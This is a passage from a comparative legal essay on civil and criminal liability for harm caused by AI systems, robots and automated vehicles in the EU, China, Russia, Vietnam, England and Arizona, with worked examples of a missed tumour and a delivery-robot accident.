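Under Article 10, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. However, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A robot driving into a wall in daylight would probably count as an obvious malfunction. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that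 defect.

These rules are hard to apply together. If a developer refuses to disclose its files, the court presumes that the software was defective, but nobody knows what the defect was, so it is hard to decide which kinds of damage are typical of it.

Article 10 also has a presumption for complex products, which may be more useful than disclosure. It applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, but can show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of the two she could not prove. DataGuidance points out that she can show the difficulties are excessive without explaining the specific characteristics of an AI system. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* nevertheless calls the stronger right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation.

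This presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a great deal by having to show only that it is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption gives a claimant almost nothing if "likely" means more probable than not. In every member state, the defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

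### One missed tumour

A claim can fail on causation even when the manufacturer is strictly liable. Suppose a hospital uses software to check lung scans. In March the software marks a patient's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. In November a second scan shows a tumour, which an expert can also see on the March scan.

The miss does not by itself prove a defect, because good software and good radiologists both miss some tumours. But suppose disclosure reveals that a faulty update in February cut the share of tumours the software found from 95% to 80%. The patient can now prove a defect, but she still has to show that it affected her. Out of every 100 tumours, the updated software misses 20, and the old version would have missed 5. If those 5 are among the 20, the update caused the other 15 misses, so there is a 75% chance that it caused hers. That would satisfy an English judge, but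 perhaps not a German judge applying the ordinary standard of proof.

If the update had instead reduced the detection rate from 95 to 91, the software would miss 9 tumours, 4 of them because of the update, so each patient would have a 44% chance of having been harmed by it. Every patient would lose on the balance of probabilities, even though the update had certainly harmed some of them.

The manufacturer will also argue that the radiologist made the final decision. Sharivkhan and colleagues do not accept this as a complete defense if the interface encourages doctors to rely too much on the software and does not warn of possible errors. They would ask whether the software was a substantial factor in the harm, and whether the doctor had the time, information and freedom to disagree with it. Under the EU directive, a radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient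 if the defect also caused the damage.

Finally, she has to show that treatment in March would have made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced an English patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. French courts compensate the lost chance itself, at a fraction of the full loss.

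Software is easier to investigate than a drug in one respect. Nobody can find out how the same patient would have fared without the drug, but an expert can run the March scan through the January version of the software. If the old version finds the tumour, the statistics no longer matter. The expert needs the scan, both versions and their settings, but doesn't need to understand how the network reached either answer. A duty to keep old versions might therefore help patients more than a duty to explain how the software works.

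### China's order to produce training records

The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion has an unusually specific rule on such records, but for copyright cases. Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) reports the judge Li Jian's explanation that the copyright owner must first produce initial evidence that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. If necessary, it must also supply the scientific theory behind its account. Li said the developer must produce this evidence because nobody else can obtain it.

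Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted in An's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026), considers this the most groundbreaking part of the copyright rules because it lets courts see inside AI's "black box". Li's reason applies equally to an AI system that misses a tumour, but the rule is in Article 12, which deals with intellectual property, and Li's explanation does not extend it to physical injury.

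Other claimants have to use the opinion's general procedural rules. According to Sun, a court can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain for objective reasons. If a party that controls electronic data refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may presume that the other side's claim about it is true. Chinese courts already had similar powers under their general rules on civil evidence. The patient can therefore ask for the software's operating records, but she has to persuade a judge to act and know enough to allege something specific about what the records contain.

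The court took a different approach for people whose faces or voices have been cloned. According to People's Court Daily, its judges knew that these victims struggle with proof and the cost of litigation. The court's opinion directs courts to use injunctions against ongoing violations. An injunction can stop a fake video from spreading before a full trial, but it can't help a patient whose tumour has already grown.

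Wu argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and that the law should not extend presumptions of fault too far. Wu would rely more generally on transparency and disclosure. Disclosure could work well against a company with good records, but a company with no records has nothing to disclose, so the law also needs a consequence for failing to keep them.

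### When the logs are missing

Sharivkhan and colleagues propose a statute for Kazakhstan that would require the preservation of logs, audit reports, risk assessments and documents on the limitations of high-risk systems, and of proof that the people affected had been properly informed. If defendants could not produce this material, the court would hold the failure against them. If the harm arose from a decision within the system's high-risk use, defendants would also have to prove that the system met proper standards of safety and control.

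Kazakh law already presumes fault, so the second part of the proposal would change little. The rule on missing records would be more valuable, because it could also help the victim prove causation.

Medical law already has rules for missing or falsified records. In Germany, if a doctor has not recorded a medically necessary step, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. Article 1222 of China's Civil Code presumes a hospital at fault if it hides, loses or falsifies medical records. Whether software logs count as medical records is less certain, particularly when the developer stores them.

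Under the EU directive's preamble, a product is presumed defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and the logs must generally be kept for at least six months. That is too short for the patient with the missed tumour, who has three years to sue under the directive from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. By November, the hospital could have lawfully deleted the March logs unless another law required it to keep them. Logs should be kept for at least as long as claims that could depend on them remain open.

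### Recorders in automated vehicles

Lawmakers have gone further with cars. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The logs would therefore reveal if the system had switched itself off a second before a crash. They show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the car failed to detect a cyclist.

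Germany requires more data from driverless cars. Their keepers must store, among other things, the vehicle's position, speed, software version and any commands from outside, especially around accidents and near misses. An injured person can demand the data she needs for her claim. Shenzhen's rules require smart cars to keep at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident, including video from inside and outside the car, for at least 30 days. The video should help a pedestrian considerably if she or the police ask for it in time.

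The ordinary crash recorder in new European cars is less useful to victims. It stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking, which EU law makes available to national authorities for accident research. Most delivery robots fall outside these vehicle rules, so the companies that build and run them largely decide what they record.

### Trade secrets, cost and state secrecy

Developers object that disclosure could expose their most valuable information, such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A competitor could finance a lawsuit to see them. The EU directive lets courts protect trade secrets, for example by allowing only a few lawyers and experts to read the files. That should be enough in most cases, though an expert who later advises another developer will still remember what they read. A developer facing a €5,000 claim might prefer to withhold its files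 and let the court presume a defect. That would often be reasonable, since the developer would keep its secret and the victim would be more likely to receive compensation.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. Searching the logs and interpreting them may cost more than the claim is worth. Sharivkhan and colleagues ask whether judges will leave victims to pay for technical experts. Presumptions are cheaper because the victim may not need to read the logs. This is a strong reason to use presumptions more widely than Wu would, at least for small claims. The manufacturer would then decide whether rebutting the presumption was worth the expense.

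State secrecy matters most when the system belongs to an army or police force, but it can affect private companies too. Chinese rules on car data, for example, treat information about traffic around military sites as "important data", which companies must handle with special care. A court can hear secret evidence in private, but it may have to take the government's word that the evidence is secret.

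An American case shows why that is risky. In 1948 a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, killing three civilian observers. Their widows sued, and the government refused to hand over the accident report. The trial judge treated the refusal as establishing negligence, much as courts now presume a defect under Article 10. In *United States v Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, contained no details of the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to make modifications meant to prevent engine fires.

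## When does harm by an autonomous system become a crime?

A civil court can order a company to pay because its records are missing or, under strict liability, even though nobody was careless. Criminal courts are much less willing to convict on either basis. When nobody intended a death or injury, a prosecutor usually has to prove that a particular person, or in some countries a company, was negligent, and the defendant gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

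### What criminal negligence requires

In England, manslaughter by negligence requires gross negligence, meaning conduct so bad that a jury considers it criminal. German law requires only ordinary negligence, and causing a death that way carries up to five years in prison or a fine. Russian and Chinese law have no general requirement of gross negligence either. Both cover people who saw a danger but wrongly trusted that no harm would result, and people who failed to see it but should have. If the defendant could not have foreseen the harm, there is no crime.

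An engineer can foresee that one robot in a large fleet will eventually hit somebody, but not which robot or why. Whether a conviction stands can depend on how much foresight the court requires, as an English case shows. In 2012 an optometrist, Honey Rose, failed to look at images of a boy's eyes that showed a life-threatening condition, and he died months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction in 2017 because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had looked. By the same reasoning, a developer who skips a safety test is harder to convict than one who runs it and ignores the result.

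German courts require only that the defendant could have foreseen the outcome and the rough course of events. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. Experts never identified the harmful ingredient, but the court accepted that the spray was the cause after ruling out other causes. Foreseeability is therefore hard to prove mainly for the first accident of its kind. A manager who has already received several reports of robots swerving into wheelchairs would gain little by arguing that nobody understands the neural network.

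German and Chinese lawyers also recognise "permitted risk", the danger that remains in a useful activity after proper precautions. In 2012, a driver near Aschaffenburg lost consciousness after a stroke. The lane-keeping system kept the car on the road into a village, where the car killed a woman and her child. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf treats such rare failures of a generally beneficial system as a permitted risk, provided the manufacturer has done what it reasonably can to reduce them.

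### When no single employee was at fault

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it failed because prosecutors could not prove that a senior individual was guilty, as English law then required.

An accident with an autonomous system could easily result from the combined decisions of separate teams. For example, one team makes a delivery robot less sensitive to obstacles, to stop it braking needlessly, and assumes that a remote supervisor will step in. Another team gives each supervisor thirty robots to watch. Both decisions may be reasonable given what each team knew.

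Parliament changed the English rule in 2007. A jury can now convict a company of corporate manslaughter if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, as long as senior management played a substantial part. Prosecutors can also use health and safety law, which doesn't require a death and makes the company prove that it could not reasonably have done more. American companies can also be guilty of manslaughter, and in 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts over a wildfire that its power line started.

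French courts can convict a company of negligent homicide only if one of its governing bodies or representatives was careless, but ordinary carelessness is enough. To convict an individual who caused the death only indirectly, they must find a more serious fault. A court might therefore convict the company but acquit an engineer.

Germany and Russia convict only human beings and impose administrative fines on companies. A German court can fine a company if a manager committed an offence, which includes failing to supervise staff properly. The court does not have to identify the manager, but one must have been at fault, so the company with the thirty robots might escape a fine. In Russia, a company is at fault if it could have complied with a rule and did not take every measure open to it. It can be fined even if no employee is guilty, but only for breaking a rule, and Russia has few rules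 that would apply to a delivery robot's software.

Chinese courts can convict "units", which include companies and public institutions, but only of offences the legislature has extended to them. These include making products that breach safety standards, if the consequences are serious, but not negligent homicide or causing a traffic accident. A mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems takes effect in July 2027, according to National Business Daily, and a manufacturer whose cars breached it might then face conviction. If a car that met every standard killed someone, prosecutors would have to look for a negligent individual, as in Germany.

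Where prosecutors cannot charge the company, they have more reason to charge an individual, and the easiest to identify is the person assigned to monitor the machine. Arizona law allows companies to be convicted, but prosecutors there charged only the safety driver after the best-known death involving a self-driving car.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In the six seconds before Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg in 2018, its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle and then a bicycle, according to WJCT. Federal investigators found that the automatic braking had been turned off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", so the person behind the wheel had to intervene (Meyer, 2019).

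In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a woman. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) notes that the office did not explain why. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's staff used for work, and that the company should share the blame.

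The case against Vasquez was much simpler than a case against Uber would have been. Her job was to watch the road, and a crash was a foreseeable result of not watching it. A case against Uber would have needed evidence about design decisions and who made them. But those decisions had made her attention the last safeguard, even though people who monitor a machine that usually works tend to lose concentration. Federal investigators later concluded that Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers had contributed to the death. Because the county attorney gave no reasons for not charging Uber, other developers cannot tell whether its conduct was lawful or just hard to prosecute.

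### China's guiding case on assisted driving

On 13 February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a man named Wang. In September 2025, after drinking, he switched on his car's assisted driving and used an illegal device to defeat its driver-monitoring system. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. According to Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), the car drove for 20 minutes before stopping in the road near his destination, where passers-by found him. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that he received a month and 15 days in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580, for dangerous driving.

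*辅助驾驶,车主不能免责* (Wei, 2026) sets out the rule that a person who activates an assistance system is still the one performing the driving task and must ensure that the car travels safely. Someone who uses a privately installed device to evade monitoring is liable as the driver even if he is not in the driver's seat.

The ruling is narrow. Wang's car had only a Level 2 system, which assists a driver without replacing one, and there was no accident, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). Drunk driving is an offence even when it causes no harm, so the court did not have to decide what Wang could have foreseen. Zhang Kewen, in *危险驾驶罪的客观不法与主观罪责*, argues that the legislature created the offence to stop drivers from relying on their self-confidence. It makes sense to treat a drunk driver's confidence in software the same way,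 but that doesn't help a court decide whether a sober driver or an engineer was negligent.

Later cases show that a conviction does not require the illegal device. In October 2026 a drunk man in Hangzhou climbed into the back seat to sleep because the driver's seat was uncomfortable. The car stopped itself after five or six kilometres, and a court convicted him on 23 November. Hangzhou Net's report on the case, *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶* (2026), mentions no device.

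In Chongqing, another drunk driver appealed on the ground that the car was defective. He had asked it to take him to a law firm, but it set off for a legal consultancy in a different region while he slept. According to Kankan News' *男子醉酒开辅助驾驶却睡着了* (2026), the appeal court upheld his conviction because the driving data showed that he had put the car in gear and activated the system himself. He also unsuccessfully challenged the reliability of the data, which came from the carmaker. Police tests supported the data, but courts should be wary of such evidence when the manufacturer could be at fault instead.

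According to CCTV's report on the Hangzhou case, a driver whose reliance on driver assistance causes a death or serious losses may instead be guilty of causing a traffic accident, which is a crime of negligence. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion likewise provides for prosecution when a driver evades monitoring and an accident follows, but it has no equivalent rule for cars that actually drive themselves.

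### Immunity in Britain, the manufacturer in France

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives immunity to the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control of a self-driving car but is not controlling it. Once the rules are in force, that person will not commit an offence because of how the car drives. The immunity ends when the time allowed for responding to the car's takeover demand runs out. It does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user can still be guilty of an offence. It also does not protect someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the system runs where it is not authorised.

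To claim the immunity, defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The proof will usually depend on the car's data, so a user who cannot obtain the data may be convicted for something the software did. The Act also creates new offences for users. Anyone who causes a death by switching on the self-driving system when the car is obviously in a dangerous state faces up to life imprisonment.

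The immunity does not transfer criminal guilt for bad driving to the company that acts as the car's authorised self-driving entity. That company usually risks only fines or the loss of its authorisation. According to Ashfords, it may face criminal liability if it provides false safety information and someone dies or is seriously injured. If the company was honest and its car ran a red light and killed a cyclist, prosecutors would have to rely on corporate manslaughter or health and safety law.

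France moved some responsibility to manufacturers in an ordinance of April 2021. According to CCFA's *Analyse et statistiques* (2024), the implementing decree came into force in September 2022. Under Legifrance's *Code de la route* (2022), drivers are not criminally liable for a manoeuvre the automated system makes while it controls the car. They must stay ready to take over, and become liable again if they don't take over in time or if they ignore a police officer's signal.

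The French code holds the manufacturer criminally liable for a death or injury only if there is proof of fault by the manufacturer or its authorised representative, so foreseeability remains a difficulty. The manufacturer owes the fine without such proof only for minor traffic offences. The French Ministry of Ecology's English summary, *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021), makes the change sound more automatic than it is by describing the manufacturer's criminal liability as "engaged" whenever the system is on.

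China's draft traffic law would treat offences by self-driving cars much as the French rule on fines does. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology told National Business Daily that the harder question is who was in control during the last few seconds, and that the party with more information should bear more of the burden of proof. That burden-of-proof rule would be fair for a fine on a carmaker but dangerous to extend to an engineer facing prison.

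### A duty to design out risk

Zhou Guangquan's *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026) is the most useful recent attempt to adapt criminal negligence to AI. Zhou, a criminal lawyer at Tsinghua University, would require the defendant to have foreseen a danger, though that danger may be uncertain and hard to specify. He rejects both the demand that a defendant foresee a fairly specific accident and the opposite theory, that a vague sense of unease is enough. A Japanese court used the unease theory in 1973 to convict the head of a factory's production section over milk powder contaminated with arsenic.

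For Zhou, the main issue is whether a system's designers and makers could control the danger. They have a duty to gather information about risks and to build in reasonable, systematic safeguards, judged by the technology of the time. A developer who never tested a robot near wheelchairs could therefore be negligent even without foreseeing a particular collision with one. Zhou limits this responsibility with the doctrine of permitted risk and the principle that people may generally rely on others to do their part.

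This approach deals with foreseeability better than the reasoning in Rose's case, because ignorance is no excuse for someone who had a duty to find out. It is less convincing when many people share the design work. It makes sense to place the duty on a company, but Chinese courts cannot convict a company of negligent homicide, so they would have to decide which engineer or manager should have built in the missing safeguard. The principle of reliance would give each of them a defence.

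Russian scholars have paid more attention to classifying robots. In *Defining 'robotics' for legal responsibility*, Ivanova, Arzhilovskiy and Kalashnikov (2025) propose distinguishing full from partial autonomy, and robots that act alone from those that work with a person. They hold that, for now, humans are responsible, and they want rules on what developers may and may not do at each stage of a system's life. Such rules would matter a good deal in criminal law, because many Russian negligence offences punish the breach of a specific safety rule. The Criminal Code punishes people who release vehicles with technical faults if serious injury or death follows, but it is unclear whether an unsafe neural network counts as a technical fault.

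Proposals in the Russian parliament have mostly concerned people who use AI to commit intentional crimes. A bill of September 2024 would have increased the penalties for offences such as fraud and theft when the offender uses a faked voice or image, and others have suggested making the use of AI a general aggravating circumstance. Neither change would apply to accidents. The general rule would also be too broad, because it would cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot only to correct his spelling, which does no extra harm.

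### Could a court punish the machine?

Liu Xianquan of East China University of Political Science and Law has argued since about 2018 that criminal law should prepare for "strong" AI, meaning machines that form a will of their own and act outside their programming. In his view, a robot that stays within its program is a tool, and the people behind it are responsible. If it decides on its own to act outside the program, Liu would punish the robot itself by deleting its data, modifying its program or, in the worst case, destroying it. Ivanova and colleagues cite a similar Russian view that robot crime may become real if software develops something like a will.

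Liu's critics reply that a machine cannot understand blame or suffer from a penalty, so deleting its data repairs it rather than punishes it. Another Chinese criminal lawyer, Liu Yanhong, attacked this kind of scholarship as anti-intellectual in 2019. Zhou argues more practically that the law should concentrate on what people did, since people are involved in every use of AI.

Liu's test is also hard to apply to software that learns. A trained model has no list of permitted actions to exceed, so almost any surprising behaviour might count either as going beyond the program or as a result of the training. Developers would have a strong reason to argue that the model went beyond its program. Destroying one copy of a model would also leave the same behaviour in all the others.

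## How would the same accident be decided in each system?

Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a crowded pavement and breaks a pedestrian's hip. A local company, the deployer, runs the robot. A foreign developer trained the model that steers it, and a local integrator connected the model to the robot's sensors and brakes. The pedestrian's loss is 1,000,000 in the local currency. She could probably collect all of it in Moscow, Hanoi, Berlin or London, but only half in Shanghai or Phoenix, Arizona.

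### The assumptions

- All three companies were careless. The developer barely tested its model near pedestrians, the integrator set up a sensor badly, and the deployer sent the robot out at rush hour.
- The court attributes 50% of the harm to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the integrator. No company's carelessness would have caused the accident by itself.
- The pedestrian did nothing wrong and can prove whatever she needs to.
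- She can't make the developer pay. The other two companies can pay in full.
- The integrator was a contractor and did not make or sell the robot. The hardware was sound, and she makes no claim for a defective product.
- In Vietnam, the robot counts as high-risk, and the deployer broke no regulation even though it was careless. It has no claim against the other companies outside Article 29 of the AI law.
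- Insurance, legal costs, punitive damages and caps on liability play no part.

### Who bears the developer's half?

The local companies can pay their own shares, so the rules differ only in who bears the developer's 500,000. Under proportionate liability, the pedestrian collects 300,000 from the deployer and 200,000 from the integrator, and bears the remaining 500,000 herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full 1,000,000 from either company. Her gain from joint liability always equals the share of whoever cannot be made to pay. If the developer's share were 90%, she would collect only 100,000 under the proportionate rule.

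Countries with joint liability still have to divide the shortfall between the local companies. If the deployer pays her and can reclaim only the integrator's own share, the deployer bears 800,000. If she sues the integrator instead, the integrator bears 700,000, so the result depends on whom she sues. Section 426 of the German Civil Code avoids this by making the remaining debtors cover a missing share, normally in proportion to their own shares. An English judge can order whatever contribution is just and equitable, and would probably reach similar figures. Article 325 of the Russian Civil Code divides a missing share equally unless the relationship between the debtors implies a different split.

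| Rule | Pedestrian collects | Pedestrian bears | Deployer bears | Integrator bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, deployer pays and reclaims only the integrator's share | 1,000,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Joint liability, shortfall split in proportion (Germany, probably England) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Joint liability, shortfall split equally (Russia) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 550,000 | 450,000 |
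| Proportionate liability (China, Arizona) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Russia's abandoned bill of March 2026 | at most 500,000 | at least 500,000 | at most 300,000 | at most 200,000 |
| Vietnam, no recourse agreement | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Vietnam, agreement to reimburse by share | 1,000,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 |

Vietnam's recourse rule also covers "related parties", according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, and the integrator should count as one. An agreement with the developer alone wouldn't help the deployer here, because the developer can't be made to pay. A deployer with enough bargaining power would ask the integrator to cover flaws in the model too. If the integrator agreed, the deployer's loss would fall to 300,000 and the integrator's would rise to 700,000.

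The figures for the Russian bill are maximums because its exemptions could have reduced them. If a court had treated the delivery company as only a user of the integrator's system, carelessness alone would not have made the company liable under the bill as KKMP summarised it. The pedestrian might then have collected only the integrator's 200,000. The exemption for hidden defects might even have left her with nothing.

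Any proportionate rule also needs percentages, which are harder to establish in court than to invent for an example. The law firm BGP Litigation (2026), in *Закон об ИИ в России*, described the bill as creating "chain" liability, under which each company answers for the stage it could influence. The firm expected that courts would need a new method for identifying the stage where the harm arose, and experts to apply it.

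Proportionate liability gives the local companies a reason to blame the absent developer. In Arizona they can ask the jury to assign fault to the developer even though it is not a party to the case. Every ten percentage points of fault they shift to the developer saves them 100,000 and costs the pedestrian the same amount. In Germany, blaming the developer would not reduce what they owe her.

### How the six courts would get there

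A Russian court would hold the deployer liable for the whole loss as possessor of a source of increased danger, so the pedestrian could recover everything from the deployer without relying on joint liability. Article 1080 requires that joint defendants caused the harm "jointly", and the court might doubt that three separately careless companies had done so. If it rejected joint liability, the equal split of the shortfall might not apply, and the deployer could bear 800,000.

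In October 2026 the legal news agency RAPSI reported a Russian Supreme Court ruling that a driver who hits a pedestrian is liable regardless of fault. In July, after a delivery robot hit a car in northern Moscow and left the scene, the lawyer Natalya Demina told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that a delivery robot is not legally a vehicle, but that the owner would have to pay for the damage. RAPSI found from court decisions that Moscow courts have nonetheless penalised a Yandex subsidiary more than 18 times in a year because its delivery robots broke traffic and parking rules. Article 1079 covers machinery as well as vehicles, so the pedestrian should not need to prove that a robot is a vehicle.

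In Germany and England, the injured woman would have to prove that the deployer or the integrator was careless. If both were, she could recover the full amount from either company, because their carelessness contributed to a single injury.

In China she would also have to prove fault, but each company would owe only its own share under Article 1172. If joint liability under Article 1171 applied instead, she could collect the full amount from any one of them. It may be hard to tell which article applies when a model, a sensor and a crowded street all contributed to the accident.

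Arizona abolished joint liability for most accidents in the 1980s. A real case there may test how its courts treat delivery robots. Trudy Perez sued a company over a collision with a food-delivery robot, saying she was seriously injured, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026).

The assumption that the integrator didn't sell the robot matters most in China. If the integrator had sold it under its own name and the model was defective, it would probably be liable as the producer for the developer's 50% as well as its own 20%. The pedestrian could then collect 700,000 from the integrator and 300,000 from the deployer. In Arizona she would still collect only half of her damages. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court held that a company that assembled a leaking water filter owed only its own share, not the share of the company that made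 the faulty part.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what the victim collects in the original accident and in two variations. In the first variation, all three companies took proper care, but an unusual reflection caused the robot's error, and nobody can prove a defect. In the second, the companies were as careless as before, but the system is a free chatbot on the deployer's website. It gives a visitor the wrong deadline for claiming a payment, and she loses 1,000,000. She has no contract with any of the companies.

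| System | Original accident | Nobody at fault | Chatbot, financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 or 1,000,000, if courts compensate such losses |
| Vietnam | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | uncertain, up to 1,000,000 |
| China | 500,000 | 0 | up to 500,000 |
| Germany | 1,000,000 | 0, or 1,000,000 if the Road Traffic Act applies | 0 |
| England | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000, or 0 with a clear disclaimer |
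| Arizona | 500,000 | 0 | at least 300,000, if the deployer is liable |
| Russia's March 2026 bill | at most 500,000 | 0 | at most 500,000 |

When nobody was at fault, the Russian and Vietnamese pedestrians still recover everything, but the deployer does worse. In Russia, the deployer can recover from others only if someone else was at fault, so it bears the full 1,000,000. A Vietnamese deployer also bears the full amount unless its agreement with the integrator covers harm that the integrator caused without being careless, in which case it could still recover 200,000.

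In Germany, the outcome depends on how the robot is authorized. If it operates under a special local permit instead of an approved autonomous driving function, the pedestrian may receive no compensation for the same injury.

If a driverless car had hit the pedestrian, she would have had a better chance of compensation in several of these countries. *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, finds that the EU, the United States and China are converging on manufacturers' liability for defects and on motor insurance as the first source of compensation. It also reports that, within China, Shanghai's Pudong district and Wuhan tend to hold the company liable when a vehicle runs unmanned, though the company may then be able to recover from others. Many delivery robots fall outside compulsory motor insurance, so a pedestrian hit by one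 lacks the protection these systems most agree on.

The chatbot changes the German result most, from full compensation to nothing, because section 823 does not protect people against purely financial loss. In England, a claim for careless advice generally succeeds only if the defendant took responsibility for the advice and the victim reasonably relied on it. Only the deployer offered the victim advice, so it would probably owe her the whole 1,000,000. It could not claim a contribution from the integrator unless the integrator was also liable to her. A clear warning not to rely on the chatbot could defeat her claim.

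In Russia, the chatbot is probably not a source of increased danger, so the deployer no longer owes the whole loss as its possessor. The doubt about whether the harm is "joint" made no difference to the injured pedestrian, but it could now cost the chatbot's user 500,000.

Vietnam's deployer-pays rule probably doesn't apply either, because it covers only high-risk systems. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies a system as medium-risk if it may confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. The victim would have to rely on ordinary civil law, though she could argue that a chatbot giving financial advice is high-risk because it can seriously damage people's "legitimate interests".

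A Chinese court would again divide liability by share, if it compensated the financial loss at all. In Arizona, the deployer would owe at least its 300,000 if it was liable for careless advice. It might owe more, because state law counts only an actionable breach of duty as fault, and the other two companies may have owed the visitor no duty.

### A Russian-American comparison from 2019

In *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (2019), Bryant Walker Smith and Andrey Neznamov compared Russian and American law on robots. They asked separately whether a company and its machine had performed reasonably, which gave them four scenarios for the manufacturer and four for the user.

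In the most difficult scenario, a manufacturer acts reasonably but its machine still behaves unreasonably. Their example was a driverless car that had been tested over billions of simulated kilometres but swerves into a truck because of sunlight conditions the tests missed. Most American states, they wrote, judge a design by the risks that were foreseeable at the time of sale, which would probably protect this manufacturer. They suggested that courts could respond by requiring manufacturers to supervise and update products after sale, reviving strict liability for unforeseeable risks, or deciding that almost any failure was foreseeable.

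Smith and Neznamov found Russian and American rules "strikingly similar". Both countries generally require fault, but make exceptions for defective products, dangerous activities and wrongs by employees. Russian lawyers speak of lawful conduct where Americans speak of reasonable conduct, a difference Smith and Neznamov considered minor. The clearest difference was in how the rules treat users. In Russia, even a careful user of a machine that performed well might have to pay, because using it could count as a dangerous activity. Most American states do not treat ordinary driving that way.

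They also set out one possible framework and tested it on a pavement delivery robot. Under this framework, a company that maintained the robot would be liable for leaving its sensors dirty, but not for the robot's failure to interpret the sensor data. The developer and the deployer would be liable for that failure even if they had been careful. If a jogger deliberately kicked the robot into a cyclist's path, the insurer would pay the cyclist and recover the money from the jogger.

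Their article mostly compares who is liable and says little about how much each party owes. They observed that joint liability varies widely between American states, but did not think robots raised particularly new issues there. They are right about the doctrine, but the rule on joint liability decides who bears the foreign developer's 500,000. A Russian court and an Arizona court could agree that all three companies were liable and still give the pedestrian very different amounts.

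They were more alert to differences in procedure, noting that Russian litigation is faster and cheaper than American litigation but that the exchange of evidence in Russia is a formality. In the robot accident, each country's procedure suits its liability rules fairly well, because the Arizona pedestrian needs the companies' files to prove who was careless, while the Russian pedestrian can recover from the deployer without them.

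Russian compensation rules have changed little since 2019. Smith and Neznamov suggested that refining the Civil Code's criteria for dangerous activities to account for robots might be a useful first step, but the legislature has not done so. The 2026 AI act put off the question of responsibility, Rossiyskaya Gazeta noted. In September 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office called for separating the responsibility of developers, deployers and the people who use the results, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ*. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that an expert draft law published in October also proposes ways to allocate responsibility for AI errors, but neither proposal is law.

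More has changed in Britain and the United States. Smith and Neznamov's 2019 comparison recommended considering a requirement that every autonomous machine have a competent company to vouch for it. Britain's 2024 Act creates such a role for self-driving cars. American courts have since tested product liability in *Benavides* and *Garcia*, though *Garcia* involved a chatbot, and the 2019 comparison covered only systems that act in the physical world.

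## Can one country rely on another's safety approvals?

A developer that sells the same driving software in Germany, Japan and Russia would prefer regulators to test it only once. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's safety approval without repeating the assessment. States have recognised each other's approvals of vehicle parts since 1959, although their courts would divide the cost of the same accident very differently. For other kinds of AI, there are few approvals to recognise yet, and some of those check a system's political content or its developer's nationality more than its safety.

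### From test results to equivalent rules

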